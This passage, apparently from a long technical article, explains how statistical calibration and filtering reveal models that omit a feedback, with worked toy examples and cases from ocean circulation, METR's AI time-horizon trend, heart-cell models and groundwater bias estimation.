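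The simple equation may also leave out balancing feedbacks. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that recent studies have found mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation, as well as signs that it is losing stability. None of the latest climate models assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change shows an abrupt collapse this century, although the panel has become less confident in that finding. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen argue that such models are biased towards stability, so the absence of a collapse in them isn't decisive. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions the assumption of a fold, because it is unclear whether simulated collapses are permanent shifts between two stable states or temporary responses.

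Direct measurements avoid the problems with fingerprints, but they accumulate slowly. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that detecting a decline with 90% confidence takes 29 to 67 years of direct measurements. Counting from 2004, detection would come between 2033 and 2071, and the later date is six years after the best estimate of 2065.

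## Signs that a parameter is covering for the model

Each filter update produces a one-step forecast error, so calibration leaves a record of these errors over time. They should look like noise if the model is right, but often do not if a parameter has been compensating for a missing term. A flexible parameter can still make them look almost like noise.

### One-step errors

To compare errors from different years, the modeller divides each by its predicted standard deviation:

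zₖ = eₖ / √(P⁻ₖ + R)

In a correctly specified linear filter with Gaussian noise, these scaled errors average zero, have a variance of 1, and are uncorrelated from one step to the next. They are uncorrelated because the filter has already used everything in past observations that could improve the next forecast. If a negative error tends to follow another negative error, the model is missing something.

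The table shows the scaled errors in the toy system, where the modeller has omitted the balancing feedback. One filter treats the growth rate as constant, and the other lets it follow a random walk with a gain of 0.5.

| Year | Constant growth rate | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| 8 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| 10 | −4.0 | −1.4 |

Measurement noise adds a random amount of up to about 2 in either direction to these expected values. An error of −1.5 in year 6 is therefore unremarkable, but −4.0 in year 10 is hard to explain by chance. The random-walk filter follows the decline in growth, so its forecast for year 10 misses by only half as much. It also predicts larger errors because it allows the growth rate to change, so a miss of the same size is less surprising.

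The average of all the errors is more informative than any single error, because a missing feedback pushes them all in the same direction. If the model were correct, the average of the nine errors should lie within about 0.65 of zero. With the feedback missing, the expected average is −1.75 for the constant filter and −0.83 for the random walk. The next table gives the probability that this test detects the fault at the 5% significance level.

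| Years of data | Constant growth rate | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 8% |
| 7 | 66% | 21% |
| 10 | over 99% | 83% |

A correct model would fail the test 5% of the time, so an 8% chance of detection is close to useless. After five years, the estimate of the initial growth rate is already 3.6 reported standard deviations too low, but the test would probably not detect a problem.

Other tests on the same errors do worse. With nine errors, the correlation between neighbouring errors must exceed roughly 0.65 to be significant. The expected correlation is about 0.4 for the constant filter and close to zero for the random-walk filter. The random-walk filter overreacts to measurement noise, so a reading that is too high tends to make the next error negative. This roughly cancels the correlation that the missing feedback creates.

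To check the spread, the modeller sums the squared scaled errors. For nine errors from a filter that is working correctly, the total should be about 9 and rarely more than 19. The constant filter clearly fails, with an expected total of 51, while the random walk passes with 14.

All of this assumes the modeller knows the measurement noise. Estimating it from the scatter of the ten growth figures would give about 0.045 instead of 0.02, because the scatter includes the decline the model can't explain. The predicted errors would then be more than twice as large. Relative to its predicted size, the year-10 error would shrink from −4.0 to −1.8, so the model would look better even though its equations were the same.

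### Drift in a parameter that should be constant

The model's fault is visible in the random-walk filter's parameter estimate but not in its errors. The estimated growth rate falls from 0.28 to 0.18 over ten years, though nothing in the model's equations accounts for the change.

Engineers have long treated movement in a supposedly constant parameter as a sign that a model's equations are missing something. Beck and Young (1976), in *Systematic Identification of DO-BOD Model Structure*, looked for such movement by recursively estimating the parameters of a model of dissolved oxygen and organic pollution in a river.

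Parameter drift is more useful if it is related to the model's states or inputs, because a clear relationship suggests what term to add. In *Analyzing input and structural uncertainty of nonlinear dynamic models with stochastic, time-dependent parameters*, Reichert and Mieleitner (2009) let parameters of a hydrological model vary randomly around an average, then looked for relationships between those variations and the model's states and inputs.

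In the toy system, this means plotting the drifting growth rate against the share of firms that use the technology. The expected estimates lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.30 and falls by about 0.024 for every ten percentage points of market share. The true feedback is a slightly steeper line from the same starting point, and the estimates fall more slowly because the filter lags. From this plot, a modeller could guess the missing factor (1 − x). But the share rose every year, and other quantities also grew over the decade, so a plot against the number of competing products might look just as good.

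Economists have found the same kind of pattern in models of the whole economy. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, estimated such a model for the United States and allowed some of its parameters to drift. The model assumes that each firm has a fixed chance of changing its prices in any period, whatever the inflation rate. They found that the estimated pricing parameters moved with inflation, which suggests that firms reprice more often when inflation is higher, and they took this as evidence against the assumption.

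A parameter can drift for reasons other than model error. The real quantity may have changed, as a virus's transmissibility does when a new variant spreads, or the modeller may have set the process noise so high that the parameter follows random errors. A steady estimate doesn't prove that the model is good either. In the atmosphere experiment by Ruiz and Pulido, the convection parameters settled at values far from the true ones.

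### The doubling time of AI task length

A widely quoted measure of AI progress has a drifting parameter of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs. It calls this the system's time horizon. Most of the tasks are in software. The horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR summarises the trend with a single parameter, the doubling time.

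*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The doubling time depends strongly on where the data start.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

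(The figure of 196.5 uses old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.)

If horizons had grown at one constant rate, all three rows would show about the same doubling time. Forecasts depend heavily on which row's rate is used. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. A year of growth would raise that to 19 hours at the slowest rate in the table and 93 hours at the fastest.

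One explanation is that the tasks or the measurements changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which by itself shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. But the doubling time also gets shorter from row to row with the old tasks, so the change of tasks can't be the whole explanation.

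Human completion time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and estimated how difficult each task was for them. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Leading systems crossed most of the easier range in 2024, which probably made growth since then look faster than the underlying progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

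METR (2026) explained in March that its statistical model had included a penalty that flattened the curves relating task length to success. The penalty raised the horizons of strong systems and tended to lower those of weak ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. When METR removed the penalty, recent horizons fell by up to 20%. Using other reasonable curves would cut them by up to 35%. Errors in the estimated task lengths might reduce the horizons of the leading systems by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

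The note did not give a new doubling time, but a rough calculation shows how much such corrections could change it. The time horizon doubled six times in about 560 days, from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or once every 93 days. If the later horizon were 20% lower, the doubling time would be 99 days. A 60% reduction would make it 120 days, still well below 196.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, supports this. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. An error that increases with task length would affect it, for example if METR gave harder tasks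 to more skilled people, but the available data did not allow a test of that.

Real acceleration is therefore a serious possibility. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this well. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

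Nearly all the models used to estimate the January doubling times came out before October 2025. An acceleration that began then may be real, but it can't explain why growth since 2024 was already faster than growth since 2019.

The curve may also never have been exponential. A hyperbolic curve, like the equation for world population, has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits much better than a hyperbolic curve, but that comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it leaves out some of the fastest growth.

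*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens, to METR's data. It proposes that the abilities of basic language models levelled off while new reasoning methods kept overall performance rising for a time. On that account, the fast growth since 2024 is temporary. METR objects that horizons show no sign of slowing and that small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. The absence of a slowdown is weak evidence against an S-shaped curve, because such a curve looks exponential in its early stages, as the toy system does. The sensitivity to small changes is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it is not evidence that there is none.

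Horizons on these tasks have most likely grown faster since 2024 than before, in which case one constant doubling time does not describe the whole record. The drift is not enough to determine which equation should replace the constant doubling time. Either a one-time change of pace or a curve that keeps steepening would shorten the doubling time in this way, and the new estimates include only 11 models that were the best available at release.

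### Separate parts of the record and simple benchmarks

METR's three periods overlap, because the data since 2019 include the data since 2024. Separate periods make a cleaner test. In the toy system, the average growth rate is 0.268 in the first five years and 0.198 in the last five. The difference of 0.070 is 5.5 times its standard deviation, so the test will almost certainly detect the missing feedback after ten years. After five years, comparing the first two years with the last three gives an expected difference of 1.1 standard deviations, which could easily occur by chance.

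The same test works with places or operating conditions instead of dates. The estimated efficiency of O'Hagan's machine was different for each range of inputs, so anyone with data from more than one range would have noticed a problem. The test misses any fault that affects all the data equally, such as an instrument that always reads too high.

Another approach compares the model with a simple statistical forecast. *Informing policy via dynamic models* (Wheeler et al., 2024) does this for three models of the cholera epidemic in Haiti, which expert teams had built to advise on vaccination. The benchmark is a standard time-series model that predicts new cases from recent ones and contains no information about how cholera spreads. A model that includes vaccination, immunity and contaminated water should be able to do at least as well. If it doesn't, something in it is probably wrong, even if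 its curve looks close to the data.

For the toy system, a suitable benchmark predicts that growth will equal last year's measurement. This forecast is crude because it includes all the noise of a single reading. The constant-growth filter is more accurate than the benchmark on average up to year 4, and less accurate from year 5. By year 10 the filter's typical error is 0.087, compared with 0.036 for the benchmark. Even the random-walk filter is less accurate than the benchmark from year 6.

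The benchmark has no theory to offer about what is missing, and beating it over short horizons proves little, as the COVID-19 forecasts showed.

### Forecasts of data held back from the fit

Longer forecasts are a harder test. The modeller fits the model to the early part of the record, forecasts the rest, and compares the forecast with the later data. Because the parameters can't adjust to those data, errors in the same direction add up.

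After five years, the constant-growth filter's forecast is wrong by 1.5 predicted standard deviations for the next year and by 5.5 for total growth over the next five years. The random-walk filter's forecasts are wrong by 0.8 and 2.3, even though its forecast margins widen quickly. The longer forecast is the better test for both filters, but checking it requires five more years of data. A ten-year record allows only one such forecast, so the modeller can't average out chance errors.

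Passing a test on held-out years is reassuring only if the feedback missing from the model had time to act during those years. The 1960 world-population formula predicted well for three decades before it failed.

A short test can settle little, as METR's trend shows. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5. Over that period, a horizon of 320 minutes would grow to just under 7 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, or just over 9 hours with one of 89 days. METR estimated 12 hours using all tasks, which favours the faster trend, but a little over 7 hours using only the tasks it had kept private. Its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so they cover both predictions.

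The forecasts diverge over time, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The faster trend reaches 16 hours after about 140 days, when the slower one predicts just under 9 hours. That 1.8-fold difference is still within the usual margin of error, and beyond that point the tasks are too short to show which forecast is right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

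Data from real work avoid that limit but introduce other differences. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's trend with records of AI use inside companies. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a task length of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, while the extrapolation is 33 times as long. This is strong evidence against applying the benchmark's horizons directly to everyday research, but weaker evidence about the doubling time, since a constant ratio between task lengths on tidy and messy work would leave the growth rate unchanged. Naam also finds slower growth, but only from June to October.

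OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in March, the company's agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If the tasks were comparable, this implies a doubling time of less than seven months, which is consistent with both 89 days and 196 days.

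## Adding a discrepancy term to the calibration

Tests can show that a model is wrong long before anyone knows which equation to change. The modeller can then keep the model and add an explicit term for its error. The standard method comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan, who wanted predictions to include the remaining uncertainty about the fitted parameters and to correct for any model error found in the data. One of their test cases was a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

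### Model, discrepancy and noise

An ordinary calibration treats each observation as the model's output plus noise. Kennedy and O'Hagan add a third part:

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions of the observation, such as the effort put into a machine, and θ for the parameters. The discrepancy term δ(x) is an unknown function that represents the difference between reality and the model's output at its best parameter values. We can distinguish δ from noise in the data because δ is the same whenever x is the same and changes gradually with x, while noise varies at random from one observation to the next.

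Nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. In the simplest version the average is zero everywhere and the modeller needs two numbers. The variance, τ², describes how large the discrepancy is likely to be. The length scale, ℓ, describes how far one must move along x before the discrepancy becomes largely unrelated to what it was. One common formula for the correlation between δ(x) and δ(x′) is

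exp(−|x − x′| / ℓ)

This equals 0.61 at a distance of half a length scale, 0.37 at one and 0.05 at three.

Suppose that τ is 0.3, ℓ is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 4, a single observation falls 0.20 below the model's output. The expected discrepancy there is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.1²) × (−0.20) = −0.18

The fraction works like a filter's gain, dividing the error between discrepancy and noise according to their variances. At x = 6, one length scale beyond the data, the expected discrepancy is 0.37 × (−0.18) = −0.07, and at x = 10 it is −0.01. The prediction is therefore nearly equal to the model's output a few length scales beyond the data.

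Sung and Tuo describe the estimation in *A review on computer model calibration*. If the model is slow to run, the modeller first fits an emulator, a fast statistical approximation, to a limited number of runs. For each trial value of θ, the modeller subtracts the model's output from the data. The remainders should follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the sum of the discrepancy's and the noise's. Their probability under this distribution gives the likelihood of that θ together with τ, ℓ and the noise variance. A sampling algorithm then explores combinations of these values. For each combination, the modeller works out δ from the remainders and adds it to the model's output to predict reality.

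### The simple machine with a discrepancy term

When the modeller fitted the straight line βx to the simple machine, more data only narrowed the posterior for β around a wrong value; the true slope is 0.65. O'Hagan reports that when he and Brynjarsdottir added a zero-mean Gaussian process for the discrepancy, the posterior became much broader and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value.

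Predictions within the range of the data were good, and at x = 1.5 they kept improving as observations accumulated. The prediction at x = 6 did not keep improving, because all the data came from inputs of 4 or less. It was still acceptable, but predictions for inputs above 6 were worse.

One line explains why β remains uncertain:

for any θ, δ(x) = reality(x) − model(x, θ) fits perfectly

Even unlimited data would reveal only the machine's real output at each input in the range, which is the sum of the line and the discrepancy. A slope of 0.65 with a negative discrepancy from losses gives the same output as a slope of 0.50 with a small positive discrepancy. The parameter β is therefore confounded with the discrepancy and is not identifiable from the data alone.

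The prior on δ therefore determines which slope is most probable. *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) cites a proof by Tuo and Wu that the most probable parameter value depends on this prior however many observations there are. The table gives exact results for the simple machine and the correlation formula above, assuming unlimited observations between 0 and 4, a τ of 0.3 and no initial preference for any slope.

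| Length scale | Estimate of β | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.543 | 0.056 |

All three estimates are slightly further from the true slope of 0.65 than the 0.565 estimated with the line alone. The process treats bonuses and losses as equally likely, so it favours a line through the middle of the data, but the line with the true slope lies above the whole curve.

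The uncertainty is more realistic, since the true value of 0.65 is now within two standard deviations of each estimate. But this depends on the choice of τ. The posterior standard deviation is proportional to τ, so a modeller who had assumed a τ of 0.1 would have found the true value between four and six standard deviations from the estimates, even with unlimited data.

The discrepancy term makes little difference far from the data. With a length scale of 2, the prediction at an input of 20 is 11.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The line alone gave 11.3, and the machine's true output is 6.5.

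### Using knowledge about the missing part

O'Hagan's remedy is to include what the modeller knows about the machine's losses. They vanish at zero effort and grow with effort, so he required the process to satisfy four conditions:

δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0, δ′(1.5) < 0

The second condition, δ′(0) = 0, makes β identifiable in principle. Reality is βx + δ(x), so its slope at the origin is β + δ′(0), which equals β under this condition. O'Hagan also defined the true value of β as this slope. The last two conditions help when the data are noisy because they rule out positive values of δ. If δ is negative, β must be larger than the real output per unit of effort at every input, and that ratio approaches 0.65 at low effort.

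Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter value only with realistic priors of this kind. To predict outside the data, the modeller also needs to know how δ behaves there, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

In the toy system, a modeller must already know a lot about the missing effect to recover the correct growth rate. With x again the share of firms using the technology, the discrepancy δ(x) = 0.30(1 − x) − g gives a perfect fit for any constant growth rate g. If the modeller knows that the missing effect depends on the share and disappears when the share is zero, then δ(0) = 0, and g must be 0.30, the correct growth rate at a share of zero. But a modeller who knew this much could almost write down the missing feedback. A modeller who only suspects that something is missing, and can't say whether it speeds up growth or slows it, has no basis for imposing this condition.

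### Other definitions of the parameter

Another response to confounding is to define more precisely which value the calibration should find. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) calls this the target value. Plumlee says that Kennedy and O'Hagan never formally defined their target value. Later statisticians inferred that it is the value whose discrepancy best suits the Gaussian process, which explains why the estimates in the table change with the length scale.

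Tuo and Wu proposed L2 calibration, which defines the parameter as the value that minimises the total squared gap over a chosen range of inputs:

∫ (reality(x) − model(x, θ))² dx

For the simple machine, this definition gives the same limits as least squares with evenly spread inputs, and these limits vary with the input range. The definition does not depend on a prior for δ, and enough data will determine the value, but it is still the wrong value that fits best.

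Plumlee keeps the Gaussian process but makes it consistent with that definition. At the minimum, a small change in θ does not alter the total squared gap, so

∫ (∂model/∂θ) δ(x) dx = 0

Mathematically, δ is orthogonal to the model's gradient with respect to the parameter. For the machine, this gradient is x, so the condition is ∫xδ(x)dx = 0. The discrepancy may curve, but it can't contain any component that changing the slope could produce. Plumlee enforces this by subtracting the part of the process's covariance that lies along the gradient. The parameter and the discrepancy then no longer account for the same feature of the data, so the posterior can narrow again.

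The value that calibration settles on need not be a physical quantity. In one of Plumlee's examples, someone throws a ball downwards with a speed of 1, gravity is 10, and air resistance, which the model omits, slows the fall. After one unit of time the ball has fallen 4.48. With the true speed and gravity, the model gives 6.0. With a speed of 1.5 and a gravity of 6, it gives 4.5, and it also matches the ball's speed and acceleration better over that period. Plumlee accepts this and treats every parameter, physical or not, as depending on reality, the model and the chosen measure of fit. This approach works for predicting the ball's position but not for measuring gravity.

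Liu, Bayarri and Berger (2009) made a third proposal, which is to restrict which data may inform which unknowns. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) describes this as splitting the analysis into modules and controlling what passes between them. It is often used to train the emulator on the model's runs alone, so that real observations cannot distort it.

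The same idea can protect a parameter. If the modeller trusts the straight line only at low effort, data from inputs of 0.1 to 0.5 could determine β, and the remaining data could inform only δ. With unlimited data, β would then settle at 0.638, much closer to 0.65 than any other estimate. This is the best-fitting value for the trusted data, so its accuracy depends on the modeller trusting the right part of the range. The method also makes the estimate less precise, because the machine's output at low effort is small compared with the noise.

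### A test on heart-cell models

In *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested discrepancy terms on simulated heart cells. To show why such a term might be needed, they first generated voltage data with one published model of a human heart cell and fitted eight parameters of a similar model to five heartbeats at one beat per second. The fit was excellent, and the fitted model also predicted the cell's behaviour at two beats per second very accurately.

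They then simulated a drug that blocks 75% of a particular potassium current. In the model that generated the data, the drug slightly lengthened each beat's electrical signal. In the fitted model, the cell never returned to its resting voltage. None of the eight fitted parameters was close to its true value, but the posterior was very narrow, so the reported uncertainty did not reflect the error. The accurate prediction at the faster heart rate could not show whether the model would predict the drug's effect, because it did not depend on the part of the model that the drug affects.

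For the discrepancy terms, Lei and colleagues used models of a single ion channel, a pore through which this current flows. They generated data from one model under a wave-like voltage pattern, with a noise level of 25 picoamperes, and fitted a simpler one, Model A, to them. They then predicted the current under two new voltage patterns, a staircase of steps and a series of heartbeats. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of each prediction.

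| Allowance for model error | Fit to the wave | Staircase | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, independent noise only | 39.4 | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| Discrepancy depends on time | 25.7 | 109.4 | 90.4 |
| Discrepancy depends on voltage and channel opening | 29.3 | 76.6 | 61.3 |
| Errors correlated over time | 45.0 | 104.9 | 85.7 |

A discrepancy term that depended on time fitted the original data almost down to the noise but made the worst predictions. It captured the error at each moment of the first experiment and repeated that pattern in the second, where the voltage varied differently over time.

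The discrepancy term had also shifted the model's parameters. When Lei and colleagues used the parameters from that calibration to predict the staircase with the channel model alone, the error was still 106.1, compared with 68.1 after calibrating without a discrepancy term. Most of the increase in error therefore came from the parameters, which the term is meant to improve.

The discrepancy term did better when it depended on the voltage and on how open the channel was, because those conditions recur in new experiments. For Model A, it still gave slightly worse predictions than using no discrepancy term. For Model B, another simplified model, it gave the best predictions, but it was unclear how much of the prediction came from the model and how much from the discrepancy term.

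When Lei and colleagues scored the methods on their stated uncertainty as well as their central prediction, assuming independent noise did worst. Assuming correlated errors did best because it gave the parameters a much wider posterior. Every method was still overconfident in some parts of the new experiments.

Lei and colleagues also tried a cruder approach on the whole-cell model. They kept all 1,079 parameter sets that came within a certain distance of the data, without ranking them. The resulting predictions for the drug varied widely but included the truth. Of these sets, 70 gave good predictions, but identifying them would have required an experiment close to the one of interest.

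The toy system has the same difficulty when the discrepancy depends on time. Suppose the modeller adds a discrepancy in the growth rate that varies by year, with a length scale of three years, and fits it to ten years of growth figures. Ignoring measurement noise, g comes out at 0.229 and the discrepancy in year 10 is −0.072, which together match that year's growth of 0.157. In the forecast, the discrepancy shrinks towards zero, so growth rises back towards 0.229. The forecast share for year 20 is 4.2, compared with 5.3 without the term and a true share of 0.955.

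Making the discrepancy depend on the share would help in another country where adoption has just begun, since the same shares would occur there. It would not fix this forecast, because the data contain no shares above 51%, so the discrepancy would fade above that level too.

### Asking experts how wrong the model is

When the data cannot determine the discrepancy, the modeller can ask people who know the model's weaknesses. Under the guidance in mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of expert assessment, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, a scientist first lists the main ways to improve the model, then estimates how much each would change the output. If the improvements are independent, their variances add, so two that would typically change the output by 3% and 4% imply a combined standard deviation of 5%. The scientist also considers which outputs each improvement would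 affect together, because this determines how the errors are correlated.

Goldstein and colleagues replace part of this judgement with experiments on the model. Internal discrepancy is their term for the part that such experiments can measure. The modeller changes things that are normally held fixed, such as the starting conditions, or lets a constant parameter vary over time, and records how much the output changes. External discrepancy is everything else, including processes nobody has thought of, and its size remains a matter of judgement.

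Goldstein and colleagues use the example of a model of a predator and its prey, whose populations rise and fall in cycles. The artificial data came from a more complex version with random births and deaths, slightly different starting populations, and rates that drifted over time. They ran the simple model with 750 parameter sets and kept the 60 that matched the first population peak, allowing for a model error of 15%. They then ran 200 altered versions of each, with different starting populations and gently fluctuating rates, and added 2% for external discrepancy. The total model error was well below 15% and varied greatly over time.

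These experiments also showed how errors at different times are related. In one run, the first observed peak was lower and slightly earlier than the model's. Since errors at the first and second peaks are correlated, Goldstein and colleagues could use the error at the first peak to correct the forecast of the second. Across the 60 runs, the corrected forecasts were more accurate and less uncertain. This is a better way to extrapolate than letting δ fade to zero, because the model determines how an error carries forward.

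The test was favourable, however, because Goldstein and colleagues created the artificial reality and chose which features to alter. In both cases they let the rates vary over time, though with different formulas. They did not add a second predator to the model, for example. If the real system had contained one, its effect would have had to fit within the 2%.

They argue that confounding is not an issue in their approach because they assess each part of the uncertainty separately. That is true in the sense that the data no longer have to determine the discrepancy. The quality of the division between parameter and discrepancy then depends on the experts' choices.

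A missing feedback is usually external discrepancy, unless someone thinks of it and writes a version of the model that includes it. Goldstein and Rougier did something close to this in 2009 with a simple model that divides the ocean into compartments and simulates a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation. They added a notional extra compartment for flows that the model left out and assessed how those flows would change each part of the model. They did not have to get the extra compartment right in detail, but they did have to suspect that the model was missing a flow.

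## Modelling error inside the filter

The discrepancy terms in the previous section mostly corrected a model's output, not its equations. That suits a machine tested at one level of effort after another. When a model runs forward in time, an error in one step also changes the starting point of the next. If every kilometre post on a motorway is 10 km out of place, every reading is wrong by 10 km. But if a driver loses 10 km to a coffee stop every hour, a forecast made at noon that leaves out the stops is wrong by 10 km at one o'clock, 20 km at two and 30 km at three.

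How fast the error builds up depends on the model. Suppose each step multiplies the state by a constant and leaves out the same small amount d. After ten steps the total error is 2d if the constant is 0.5, 10d if it is 1, and 16d if it is 1.1. A correction to the output would need a different size at every forecast horizon, whereas a correction inside the equation is just d:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, θ) + δ(xₜ) + noise

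Here x is the state, f is the model's equation, and δ is the model's error in one step. *Quantifying simulator discrepancy in discrete-time dynamical simulators* (Wilkinson, Vrettas and colleagues) gives a further reason for putting δ there. An output discrepancy for a 180-day record is a function that maps starting conditions to 180 numbers, so the record provides only one example of it, compared with 179 examples of a one-step error.

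### A constant bias

The simplest choice for δ is a constant. *A Study of Sequential Bias-Aware Data Assimilation Methods with Parameter Uncertainty* (Plazas, 2024) traces this choice to Friedland, who in 1969 ran a second filter for the bias alongside the main filter for the state. Dee and da Silva (1998) later used the estimated bias to correct the forecasts as well.

This separate-bias filter updates in two stages. Let b be the distance by which the model's fault puts the forecast ahead of the car, starting at zero. The filter needs a variance for b, and Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2016), in *Data assimilation in integrated hydrological modelling in the presence of observation bias*, take a fixed fraction γ of the forecast variance. In the car example the forecast variance was 16, so a γ of 0.25 gives 4. The gain for the bias is

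K_b = 4 / (4 + 16 + 9) = 0.14

The car is 10 km short of its forecast, so b rises to 1.4 km. In the second stage, the filter subtracts b from the forecast to get kilometre 268.6, then updates the position as usual, to 263.1. If the driver stops every hour and the gains stay the same, b reaches 6.7 km after five hours and 9.1 km after ten, approaching 10 km. The speed can stay at 90 km/h if the modeller has fixed it there.

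The fraction γ determines how quickly the filter attributes errors to bias. Rasmussen and colleagues used 0.1 in a groundwater model. When they tried 0.3 on real data, the estimated biases grew but became unstable, because the filter did not separate them from random errors and real changes in the groundwater.

The alternative is to append b to the state, as one would a parameter. The filter can then use the correlation between bias and state, which the separate-bias filter ignores, but it needs more copies of the model to estimate that correlation. In a simulated test by Rasmussen and colleagues, this version's average error in the bias was 0.47 m with 50 copies, which was worse than assuming no bias, and 0.22 m with 200. The separate-bias filter's error was 0.20 m with only 50 copies.

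### Feeding the bias back into the model

Having estimated a bias, the modeller must decide whether the next forecast starts from the corrected state. Plazas writes the two options in one set of equations, which come down to this:

with feedback: xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, θ) − b, yₜ = xₜ + noise

without feedback: xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, θ), yₜ = xₜ − b + noise

"Feedback" here means the filter's correction, not feedback loops in the real system. Without feedback, the model keeps running from its uncorrected state, and b is the total gap between that state and reality. This treats the fault as an output error, which works for misplaced kilometre posts, but for the coffee stops b would have to grow by 10 km every hour. With feedback, b is the error added in each step, which stays at 10 km for the coffee stops. Plazas cites Drécourt, Madsen and Rosbjerg, who consider the feedback version more versatile for this reason.

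Modelling error inside the filter has a drawback when the filter must also estimate parameters. Plazas tested this with the Lorenz-96 model, the ring of interacting variables from the earlier filter experiments. Its one parameter is a constant forcing F, which acts equally on every variable. Plazas added a constant bias b to the same equations, with true values of F = 7 and b = 1, and ran a filter with 1,000 copies of the model that observed all 20 variables. The sum F + b soon converged on the correct value of 8, but F and b did not converge individually, and the copies ended up spread along the line F + b = 8.

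Another experiment removed the feedback from the filter and also changed the artificial truth, putting the bias in the observations instead of the dynamics. The filter found both F = 8 and b = 1 with high confidence, and Plazas concludes that a filter without feedback can separate the two. The experiment shows that a filter can distinguish a wrong forcing from a wrong instrument, but not that removing the feedback would help to separate a wrong forcing from a missing term in the equations.

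A filter can separate a bias from a parameter only if they affect the forecasts differently. In Lorenz-96 both add a constant to every variable, so no amount of data can separate them. The toy system has the same problem, because the modeller's growth rate g is also a constant and the forecasts depend only on the sum of g and the bias. In the equation xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + b, the parameter a multiplies the state, so the filter can separate a from b if the state varies enough. When x is 2, the pairs a = 1.1, b = 0 and a = 1.0, b = 0.2 both forecast 2.2. When x is 4, they forecast 4.4 and 4.2. A record in which x stays close to 2 is therefore not enough to distinguish the two pairs.

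Rasmussen and colleagues showed this in a realistic groundwater model of a 440-square-kilometre Danish river catchment. They added constant biases to the water-level readings from 24 wells and estimated those biases together with five parameters. As in Plazas's second experiment, the errors were in the measurements. Normally, if the filter moves the simulated groundwater to a wrong level, the model drifts back between updates, which reveals the bias. In a few wells, the estimated bias was wrong but the model did not drift, because the parameters were also wrong and kept the groundwater at the wrong level. The forecasts then matched the readings, so the filter corrected neither error.

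With real measurements, the average size of the estimated bias was 0.63 m when the biases were part of the state and 0.19 m with the separate-bias filter. The parameter estimates also differed. The two runs used different ensemble sizes and damped the updates differently, so the bias method may not be the only cause. Still, a threefold difference from the same wells suggests that the data did not determine the biases very well.

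Using a second kind of measurement, river flow, made the estimates of the well biases more accurate. In the simulated test, where the river-flow data had no bias, removing them increased the average error in those estimates by 58%.

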